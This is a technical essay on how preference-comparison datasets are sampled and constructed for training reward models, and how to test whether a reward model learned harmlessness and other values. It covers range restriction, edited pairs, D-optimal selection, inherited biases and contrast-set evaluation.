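Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. In each comparison, the annotator chose among four responses, which gives three pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. For the first turn of a conversation, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three responses together and a default answer separately. For later turns, it wrote all four together.

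About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves and explained 44% of their choices in writing. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same responses.

The annotators are less representative than the people in the survey. They all had to know some English, and they were more educated than Zhang and colleagues had intended. A subset of 2,215 people roughly matches the target populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

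The dataset is probably a poor source of information about harm. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to avoid subjects such as physical health, politics, hate speech and terrorism when it generated the prepared prompts. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the sampling instruction does not call for responses that differ in how dangerous they are.

The instruction to represent diverse values may also have caused the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that Movva and colleagues found in the dataset.

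It is also unclear how much the dataset reveals about differences between individuals. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used people's choices to fit weights on an existing reward model's embeddings, with one set shared by everyone and an adjustment for each annotator. On new pairs from Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted 71% of choices correctly, while the original reward model predicted 64%. The individual adjustments did not measurably improve predictions on Community Alignment or PRISM.

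The method can detect individual differences if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement between two groups in PRISM's embeddings, accuracy on the altered data rose from 54% to about 83%. They caution that real differences may be weaker, or that the embeddings may represent them differently. Movva and colleagues found a small benefit from adjusting for individual tastes in Community Alignment, but it concerned whether people prefer paragraphs or lists. Offering people responses that express different values makes it possible to learn who prefers which, but doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn it.

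None of these studies isolates the effect of negatively correlated sampling on a reward model trained on human choices. Researchers could isolate it by having the same people judge independently sampled and negatively correlated sets of responses to the same prompts, training one reward model on each set of choices, and testing both models on the same new pairs.

### Safer models and harmlessness

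By the same arithmetic, independent sampling should provide less information about harmlessness as language models become safer. If a model gives a harmful response to a dangerous request 30% of the time, two independent responses differ in harmlessness 42% of the time. If it does so 5% of the time, they differ about 10% of the time, and at 1%, about 2%. This is an inference from how independent sampling works, not a measured trend in preference datasets.

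OpenAI's human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe. At that rate, at most 18% of independently sampled pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe response. The share would be lower if the unsafe responses were concentrated on a few prompts.

Having few comparisons that include harmful responses may not matter much if the chatbot also rarely produces them in use, because the reward model will seldom have to rank one. But the chatbot's responses change during reinforcement learning. If harmful ones become more common then, the reward model will have to rank them after training on few such comparisons.

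Asking for diverse responses may not solve this problem, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will probably also refuse to write the dangerous response in a set of four.

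## Making and selecting pairs that differ

When sampling doesn't produce the difference a developer needs, the developer can create it deliberately or generate many responses and select pairs that differ. In negatively correlated sampling, the developer asks for diverse values without specifying which ones, so the choice is left to the model. Other methods give the developer more control, but each can introduce unwanted differences.

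### Asking for a named difference

The simplest method is to tell a language model what to vary. To compare religious and secular tone, a developer can send the same question twice, asking first for an answer that draws on faith and then for one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prepared their survey similarly, but also selected the responses by hand.

Some general-purpose datasets use a looser version. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects responses from 30 language models and gives each one a principle picked at random from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Two responses to the same prompt therefore follow different principles about two-thirds of the time. But all three principles describe good behaviour, so this is a poor way to get a dishonest response to compare with an honest one.

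A model may also change more than the instruction mentions. If someone asks for a blunt answer, it might also be shorter and less accurate. The developer can separate two such changes by varying them independently, for example by asking for four responses: blunt and short, blunt and long, gentle and short, gentle and long. If the model follows the instructions, the differences in bluntness and length are uncorrelated across the six possible pairs. The developer still has to score the responses to check whether it did.

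If a safety-trained model refuses to write the harmful response in a pair, a person or an older or less restricted model could write it, but then the two responses will probably differ in style as well as harmfulness.

### Editing one response

Editing avoids most of these side effects. Someone could take a harmless answer about campfires, add one reckless tip, and leave every other sentence unchanged. The two versions have nearly the same length, tone and style, so these features can't explain which one annotators prefer.

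Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* how much a language model can learn from a small constructed difference. They prepared responses with different numbers of bold section headings and used them to train a small Llama model with DPO. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 such headings per response.

| Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average after training |
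|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

When both responses in a pair had three headings, training changed almost nothing, as we would expect when the dimension is constant within pairs. When the preferred response had three headings and the other had two, the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Those pairs showed that more headings were better, but not how many would be too many. Somebody who prefers three headings to two presumably doesn't want 81, and a developer can only find that out from pairs with more headings in them.

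Pukdee and colleagues warn that edited pairs may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the model fits if the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, but an edited copy is not independent of its original. The model can still fit without independence if annotators choose between the two versions with Bradley–Terry probabilities, however the developer made the pairs. The warning matters most when a developer skips the annotators and labels every edited version as the better one. The edited version then always wins, which no finite scores can reproduce under the model.

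Pukdee and colleagues also simulated preferences that violated the Bradley–Terry assumptions. Training still approached the best-fitting scores, but with 131,072 comparisons the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the assumptions held.

Real annotators may break the assumptions too, because a single difference between two otherwise identical texts is easy to spot. Suppose 98% of them pick the politer of two such texts, which implies a score difference of 3.9. In ordinary pairs with the same gap in politeness, many other differences also affect the choice, so the politer response might win only 70% of the time, even if those differences favour neither side on average. That implies a score difference of about 0.8. A reward model trained mainly on edited pairs would then give politeness too much weight in ordinary comparisons. Edited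 pairs are good evidence of a weight's sign, but the developer needs some ordinary pairs to check its size.

### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Geng and colleagues also propose a method that needs neither instructions nor annotators. One language model writes the chosen responses, and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected ones. The researchers tested the method on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. DPO on pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, raised it to 63.0.

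They then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the quality of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32-billion or 14-billion one left the trained model worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO trained it to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own.

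The method seems to work badly for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues tried it with pairs from Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Of the nine ways of choosing pairs they compared, it produced the best language model after DPO but the worst reward model. It improved the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs from all 30 models.

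Melikidze and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. When the same two models write every pair and the larger one always wins, a reward model can fit the data by rewarding the larger model's style. If the larger model is more accurate but also writes longer introductions, for example, the comparisons can't show which trait to reward. A developer who paired a safety-trained model with one that had no safety training to teach harmlessness would risk the same failure. Using many different models and asking people to judge the pairs should reduce that risk.

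### How far apart the responses should be

Responses can also differ too much to be useful. If the weight on harmlessness is 1 and two responses differ only in harmlessness, by d, the pair contributes d²·p(1 − p) to the Fisher information. Shen and colleagues compare very wide pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

The last column in the table below shows the weight a developer would estimate from a very large sample if annotators chose at random, through carelessness or slips, in 4% of comparisons.

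| Difference d | Safer response wins | Information from one pair | Estimated weight with 4% random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 99.995% | under 0.01 | 0.39 |

The most informative difference is about 2.4, where people choose the safer response roughly 11 times out of 12. Pairs with larger differences provide less information and are more easily distorted by carelessness. At a difference of 10, nearly every choice of the less safe response is a mistake, so the estimate depends more on how often people misclick than on how much they mind harm.

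The best difference for a weight w is 2.4/w, but the developer doesn't know w in advance and can use the win rate as a guide. If annotators split almost evenly on the constructed pairs, the responses are probably too similar, and if nearly all annotators agree, the responses are too far apart.

A developer can also make wide pairs informative by giving the more harmful response a compensating advantage. Suppose two responses differ by 5 units of harmlessness, but the more harmful one is so much more useful that people are evenly divided. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the information is 6.25, nearly 40 times as much as without the advantage. This only helps if other pairs have already given a precise estimate of the weight on usefulness, because a single trade-off pair measures one weight relative to the other. The trade-off must also be believable, which may be hard to arrange for very dangerous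 requests.

Experiments with DPO also suggest avoiding the most extreme pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with an existing reward model and tried different ways of pairing them. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they got the best results by pairing a response two standard deviations above the prompt's average with one two standard deviations below it. The model trained on these pairs won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, about 3 points more than when trained on the best response against the worst. Pairing responses one and two standard deviations above the average gave only 34.6%. The best-against-worst pairs were the easiest to fit in training, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. These results concern language models trained directly on the pairs,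 so the best pairing for a reward model might be different.

In Pukdee and colleagues' simulation with 16 items, very easy and very hard negatives (rejected responses with very low or very high scores) both lowered connectivity. The setup ties the chosen responses to the rejected ones, so when the rejected items come almost entirely from the bottom of the scale, the chosen ones do too, and the rest of the scale drops out of the comparisons. The simulation therefore supports spreading comparisons over the whole scale. It doesn't test how wide each pair should be, so the result for easy negatives doesn't add to the evidence against wide pairs.

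They also adjusted the distribution of rejected items to raise connectivity. This improved accuracy only when the true scores were far enough apart to learn from.

### Choosing pairs from a large pool

A developer can generate more responses than annotators could compare and pick the most informative pairs, rather than construct each difference. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, picks the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The determinant is large when the joint uncertainty about all the weights is small.

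Maximising the determinant favours neglected dimensions. Suppose the comparisons provide 100 units of information about detail and 1 unit about harmlessness, with no overlap, so the determinant is 100 × 1 = 100. One more unit about detail raises it to 101, while one more unit about harmlessness doubles it to 200. If no pair is informative about harmlessness, the determinant is zero, however informative the pairs are about other dimensions.

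*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people rate two answers to each of many questions, and only one question has an answer that provides information about a particular feature. With 1,000 questions, random selection would give that question 0.1% of the ratings, while the D-optimal share works out to half. Repeating one question thousands of times makes sense only if every rating provides new evidence about the feature. In a real dataset, the ratings would also reflect that question's quirks, so it would be better to write many similar questions.

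Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses from three language models. D-optimal selection, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, gave the best and most stable results. It worked better when they retrained the reward model after small batches of new labels, because the method depends on current estimates of p. An existing reward model provided the labels, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when human labels are inconsistent.

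Melikidze and colleagues tested other rules on about 60,000 prompts, each with responses from their 30 models. Most of the rules use a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. A large language model judged the selected pairs. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the language model tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues regard differences of at least 0.008 on the language model tests and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant.

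| Rule | Pair it selects | Language model after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| MaxMin | best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | the fixed large and small Qwen models | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | two responses that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
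| MaxMinLCB | a reliably good response and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | one that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option quickly, so they tend to compare two strong responses. Both produced worse reward models than random selection did, as we would expect from range restriction at the top of the scale. DeltaUCB did best, but it beat random pairs by only 0.061. Random pairs from 30 quite different models already vary a lot.

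DeltaUCB's success can be consistent with the argument for moderate differences. If most random pairs differ by less than the optimal amount, a rule that seeks large gaps will usually select pairs closer to that amount. DeltaUCB also favors pairs with more uncertainty, so it doesn't select only pairs whose result is obvious.

None of these rules can find a difference that the pool doesn't contain. The D-optimal rule also depends on the features it uses, so if they don't distinguish a correct dose from a dangerous one, the rule won't favor pairs that differ in that way. The large-gap rules select for differences in overall quality, so they can miss pairs of responses that are equally good overall but differ completely in religious outlook. A developer who cares about one specific dimension may do better to score the pool on that dimension and select pairs by those scores.

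### When the range changes the weight

Earlier we saw that selecting on a predictor makes a slope harder to estimate but doesn't change it. This assumes that people give each unit of harm the same weight whatever else they have been reading. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt this assumption.

Multiattribute utility theory is a standard way of analysing choices between options with several attributes. Analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, so the attribute's weight is the value of moving from worst to best. If the range doubles, the weight should double too, because the step from 0 to 1 now covers twice as much.

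People adjust their attribute weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found a smaller adjustment than the theory requires with both methods they tested. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments and found that when people directly stated how important each attribute was, their answers didn't respond to the range at all. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had already tested critics' claims that such weights ignore the range.

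Suppose responses normally differ by up to 1 unit of harm, people give harm a weight of 1 over that range, and a developer widens the range to 5 units. If people fully adjust to the wider range, the weight over it rises to 5, which is still 1 per unit. If they make half the required adjustment, it rises to 3, or 0.6 per unit, and if they don't adjust, it stays at 1, or 0.2 per unit. In the last two cases, a reward model trained on the widened pairs would underestimate how much people mind the small differences common in ordinary use.

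It is unclear how much this affects preference data. Annotators choose between whole responses and don't state weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber found less bias when they inferred weights by regression than when people stated ratios of importance. Fitting a reward model is more like the regression. But annotators who have just read twenty sets of weapon instructions could easily come to see a reckless remark as trivial.

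A developer can measure the effect by giving the same pairs to two groups of annotators. One group sees them among natural pairs and the other among widened pairs. If the range makes no difference, the two groups should choose the safer response in the shared pairs about equally often.

### When the pairs cannot differ

When nobody is willing to produce the other response in a pair, or when showing it to annotators would be wrong, the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

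Absolute ratings are one option, since they can use differences between prompts. They needn't be precise: the method in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* needs only labels such as good, normal and bad to mark its two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. The method assumes a normal distribution, so the average reward is 1, because half of the ratings lie above that threshold. About 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its average, so the standard deviation is also 1.

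But ratings can't replace variation that is missing altogether. If every response in the dataset is harmless, the ratings contain no more information about harm than the comparisons do.

Separate safety labels are more direct. Some developers train a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, on both comparisons of which response is less safe and labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons force the model to rank one of two harmless responses as less safe. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and in their constructed example the comparisons push a response labelled safe onto the unsafe side of the scale.

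This problem doesn't arise in every comparison dataset. If annotators can declare a tie, or if many people judge each harmless pair and split evenly, the best-fitting scores are equal. The developer can also give the labels more weight. But a typical dataset has one forced choice per pair, and a flexible model may fit whatever accidents produced that choice.

Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model only on labels of safe or unsafe, and report that it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and is told that doing so without a lockpick isn't realistic. An earlier cost model, trained partly on comparisons, gave this response a harm score of 0.80, while theirs gave it 0.05. They also find that the earlier model is oversensitive to words like "lock picking", so the example doesn't show how much of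 the error came from the comparisons.

Another drawback is that their labels count any response that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which would probably include some useful answers to borderline requests. The labels also don't measure how much helpfulness people would give up for safety, so the developer has to decide that, for example by multiplying the two grades as OpenAI does.

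Written reasons help when two responses differ in several ways at once. If the safer response is also politer, an annotator can say which mattered. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested a version of this with a car-racing game. Users compared clips and could give safety as the reason for their choice. An ordinary preference might count as a target probability of 0.75, and one based on safety as 1. In experiments with real users, these reasons could make the car drive more safely, though it sometimes performed worse.

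Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, whereas a target of 1 always pushes the scores further apart. The targets therefore partly encode the researchers' view that safety should come first. Kazantzidis and colleagues also had users drive in a learned simulator, where they could safely leave the road and produce the unsafe clips that the comparisons needed. For language models, the reasons alone would not help with a pair in which both responses are equally safe.

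### Dividing a budget of 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons and wants to estimate the weight on harmlessness, whose true value is 1, with a standard error of 0.05. If 1% of natural pairs differ in harmlessness, each by one unit, using all 10,000 comparisons on natural pairs would give the standard error of 0.23 calculated earlier.

A standard error of 0.05 requires a Fisher information of 400. If the developer constructs equal numbers of pairs that differ by 1, 2 and 3 units, each pair provides information of 0.20, 0.42 or 0.41 respectively, an average of about 0.34. Roughly 1,170 pairs would then be enough if they differed in nothing else. If differences in harmlessness still have a correlation of 0.7 with differences in refusal after careful construction, the variance of the estimate nearly doubles and the developer needs about 2,300 pairs.

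| Type of pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Natural | 7,200 |
| Constructed to differ in harmlessness | 2,400 |
| Shown to two groups to check the effect of range | 400 |

Using three widths loses little precision compared with putting every pair at 2.4 units. It lets the developer check whether the preference for safety grows in a straight line, and it protects against a wrong guess about the weight. The 2,400 pairs should cover several kinds of harm and come from a mix of prompted responses, edits and different models, so that no single method's side effects always accompany the safer response. With four kinds of harm and 600 pairs for each, the standard error for each kind would be about 0.10.

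Most of the comparisons are still natural pairs because these show how people weigh all the other dimensions, including ones the developer hasn't thought of. Using 7,200 natural pairs instead of 10,000 raises the standard errors on those dimensions by at most 18%. Doubling the constructed pairs to 4,800 would reduce the standard error on harmlessness only from 0.05 to 0.035, and would leave fewer than half of the comparisons for natural pairs. A developer who cared mainly about safety might still double them.

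The remaining 400 comparisons come from 200 pairs that differ by two units. Each pair is judged twice, once by an annotator who mostly sees natural pairs and once by an annotator who mostly sees constructed ones. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' weights is about 0.15, which is small enough to detect a weight that has halved.

It makes sense to collect these first, along with a few hundred of the other pairs, because they also test the assumption that the weight is 1. If the weight is 1, the safer response should win about 88% of the time. If it wins 98% of the time, the weight is closer to 2 and the most informative difference is only 1.2 units. The developer should then make the responses in each remaining pair differ less in safety.

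## Testing the reward model on a dimension its training pairs left constant

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, much of it about what people consider harmful. The reward model may therefore score harmful text low even if none of its own training pairs differed in harm. This is the main objection to worrying about range restriction in preference data. It is consistent with the algebra, which shows only that the comparisons can't determine the weight on harmlessness. But it means that auditing the preference dataset isn't enough, because the audit can't show what the model learned in pretraining.

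### Where an untrained preference comes from

If a reward model is a weighted sum of named dimensions and every weight starts at zero, the weight on a dimension that never differs between the two responses in a training pair stays at zero. Developers make a neural reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with a new layer that outputs the score w·z, where z is the list of numbers that the rest of the network computes from the response. Unlike the terms in the weighted sum, most of these numbers do not correspond to a single named dimension.

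Suppose z has two entries and training changes only w, which starts at zero. If every training pair differs only in politeness, which moves z by (1, 0), training can change only the first entry of w, say to 2. If replacing a harmful response with a harmless one moves z by (0.6, 0.8), the harmless response scores 1.2 points higher, although no annotator chose between the two. In another language model, the same replacement might move z by (−0.6, 0.8), and the harmless response would score 1.2 points lower. Both reward models fit the training pairs equally well.

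In practice, training usually changes the rest of the network too, so z shifts. A preference the model had at the start can then shrink, grow or reverse.

### Freedom and love

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at how it ranked possible one-word answers. They used 54 wordings, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

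Two dictionaries compiled by psychologists connected words with values. One lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The other covers authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity.

In answer to questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. For the best thing, Llama-based models also ranked authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and care, loyalty and sanctity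 lower.

Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could explain some of the contrast. But Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of a small Gemma and a small Llama model, before and after instruction tuning. They then trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings.

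With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. With subsets of the Unified Feedback dataset, the final gap shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap from both models didn't close even with the largest number of comparisons tested. There was also a large gap between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method meant to preserve the original model's abilities.

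Christian and colleagues did not measure how often the paired responses differed in agency or communion, so their experiment doesn't directly test a dimension that never varies. We would expect slow convergence if few pairs were informative about these values, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. Scores for one-word answers may also poorly predict how a reward model scores whole paragraphs.

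Still, two developers who used the same comparisons could end up with reward models that have different values, and neither model would be neutral. Whether that is a problem depends on the value. An inherited bias against poisoning is welcome, but a preference for freedom over love that nobody chose is harder to justify to users who don't share it.

### Training on pairs in which both responses are sound

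Puri and Prakash (2026) ran a closer test as a control experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They further trained two strong reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, each on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in a pair gave sound advice, and the chosen one was more polite. They then tested the models on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice in eight fields, from medicine to home repairs, and on 800 pairs of responses to open-ended questions.

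The table shows the results before and after the extra training. The last column is the average gap between the sound and harmful responses, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across pairs.

| Reward model and test | Harmful response scored higher | Average gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, advice | 0% → 9.5% | 37.1 → 3.0 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
| Llama, advice, all parameters trained | 0% → 19.4% | 37.1 → 1.4 | 2.8 → 0.9 |
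| Qwen, advice | 0% → 7.3% | 20.7 → 3.1 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| Llama, open-ended questions | 0.5% → 0.1% | 31.8 → 6.6 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Qwen, open-ended questions | 1.1% → 0.6% | 15.6 → 5.7 | 2.1 → 2.5 |

The preference for sound responses mostly survived, which supports the objection. But on advice, the gap between the scores of sound and harmful responses fell to less than a sixth of its original size in all three cases, and it also shrank relative to its spread. The results were worst on medical advice, the subject of the training pairs, where the Llama model scored the harmful response higher in 22% of pairs, or 40% when Puri and Prakash trained all of its parameters. On the open-ended questions, the scores shrank roughly uniformly and the ranking hardly changed.

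Some of the damage probably came from features other than harm. The polite answers were 29% longer than the others, contained 37% more hedging words such as "might", and were less specific. The harmful responses in the advice test also tended to contain more hedging. A reward model that learned from the training pairs to score hedging higher would therefore raise the scores of harmful advice somewhat.

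These reward models had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, so the experiment shows what happens to an existing preference rather than what pretraining alone provides. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

### Falling back on length and compliance

A reward model can also score an unfamiliar difference by whatever simple pattern worked on its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such patterns using 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained a small Llama model as a reward model 25 times on different subsets of the annotators. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five. The average probability that the models gave to the annotator's choice in the 20 runs, minus the average in the other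 five, measures how much they had to memorise that pair.

Verhoeven and colleagues then labelled each response for 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and compliance, and added information about the annotators and conversations. A small neural network used the differences in these features to predict how well the reward models would do on each pair. It explained 52% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. It also explained 39% and 33% of the variation in the difference in performance between seen and unseen pairs.

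The reward models tended to do well on unseen pairs when people had preferred the longer, more complex or more compliant response. When people had preferred a short response or a refusal, the models often predicted the choice correctly only after training on that pair. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had learned to give higher scores to the styles of the popular language models.

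Verhoeven and colleagues expect reward models to rely on these patterns even more on pairs further from the training data. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, because they tested only new annotators from the same two datasets, with five held-out runs per pair. Such reliance would make reward models worse at judging harmlessness, because the longer and more compliant answer to a dangerous request is usually the more harmful one. The prediction also fits the earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that reward models trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance on harmlessness.

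### The contrast-set test

A developer can find out what a particular reward model does with a dimension that its training pairs left constant. The test has five steps:

1. Build a contrast set of a few hundred held-out pairs that differ on the dimension and as little as possible on anything else. Editing one response is a good way to do this. The preferred response should be the longer one in about half of the pairs.
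2. Measure accuracy, which is how often the preferred response scores higher, and the average score gap. Divide the gap by the standard deviation of the gaps on ordinary pairs, because reward models use different scales.
3. Compare the results with the language model from which the reward model started.
4. Train the reward model again with several random seeds and at least two base models.
5. Add informative pairs to the training data, retrain, and repeat the first two measurements.

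With 400 contrast pairs, accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A disputed dimension, such as religious versus secular tone, may have no correct answer, so the developer should report which side the reward model scores higher and compare that with what the intended users prefer.

An ordinary benchmark cannot replace the contrast set. In their main experiment, Puri and Prakash trained the same two reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful response was labelled as better. The Llama versions then scored the harmful response higher in 88% to 98% of the advice pairs. Their overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, and both still scored higher than the original Qwen model. On the benchmark's safety questions, they lost 7 and 11 points but still ranked most responses correctly. A contrast set about bad advice may therefore reveal little about dangerous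 requests, and a developer who cares about several kinds of harm needs pairs for each.

For the starting point in step 3, the reward model's own scores are usually meaningless, because its new scoring layer starts with random weights. Puri and Prakash instead compared the average log-probability per token that the original language models gave to each response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the harmful response the higher value in 24.8% of the advice pairs, and Qwen3-8B did so in 22.5%. Both models leaned towards sound advice before any reward training, though instruction tuning may have contributed. Probabilities also depend on how fluent and predictable a text is, so a developer should compare only the direction of the preference, not its size.

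Repeating the training matters because models that agree on ordinary data may disagree elsewhere. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, pairing each of five pretraining seeds with each of five fine-tuning seeds. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But on two of the tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. A developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore underestimate how much the result depends on the base model.

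Reward models built on the same base model can still score responses differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* describes a 2025 experiment with ten scoring layers trained on the same data and the same frozen Gemma model. Their scores differed substantially, and by more than a constant offset, which would cancel when comparing two responses.

### Reading the results

The pattern across seeds and base models helps explain the accuracy.

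| Accuracy | Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | changes from seed to seed | neither the data nor the base model fixes the preference |
| Near 50% | stable | the score ignores the dimension, or the network doesn't represent it |
| Well above 50% | stable across seeds but not base models | the preference comes from the base model |
| Well above 50% | stable across seeds and base models | the base models share the preference, or the contrast set contains an unintended cue |
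| Well below 50% | stable across seeds | a preference for something else, such as compliance, has carried over |

Reward models can agree and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging over several reward models reduced errors but couldn't remove those that all the models shared, such as giving high scores to overly long summaries.

High accuracy isn't always enough either. The two responses in a contrast pair are alike in other respects, so accuracy only shows whether the weight has the right sign. If being harmless adds 0.3 points to a response's score and being more detailed adds 2, a detailed harmful response will beat a vague harmless one. The score gap within a contrast pair gives some idea of the weight's size, but the developer needs people's choices on pairs that trade harmlessness against something else to know whether that size is right.

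The fifth step tests whether missing information was the problem. The control is a reward model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs. If accuracy rises with the informative pairs but not with the ordinary ones, range restriction was probably the cause. If accuracy was already high and only the gap changes, the inherited preference matched the annotators' in direction but not in strength. If nothing changes, the annotators may be divided, the added pairs may be too few or too similar, or the network may not represent the dimension.

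The added pairs should come from a different source than the contrast set. Otherwise the reward model could appear to have learned the value when it had only learned one writer's habits. Puri and Prakash used DeepSeek to write the training pairs on harmful advice and Claude to write the test pairs. They also generated the sound and harmful responses separately, so that the model writing them wouldn't make the contrast obvious.

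Their harmful pairs show that a thousand informative pairs can overturn even a well-established preference. In an early example in the desirable direction, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* compared language models trained only on helpfulness data with models also trained on harmlessness data. The models trained on both were significantly more harmless, so pretraining had not made the harmlessness comparisons unnecessary. The added data included new prompts as well as new comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

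### What probing adds

If a reward model scores near 50% on the contrast set, a developer needs to know whether the network fails to represent harmlessness or represents it without using it to compute the reward. A probe can help answer this. It is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a response is harmful, from the network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed.

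*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a set of probing tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each dimension has about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses for training the probe and about 1,000 for testing it. The easy version has two labels per dimension, and the hard version has three, such as harmful, slightly harmful and harmless.

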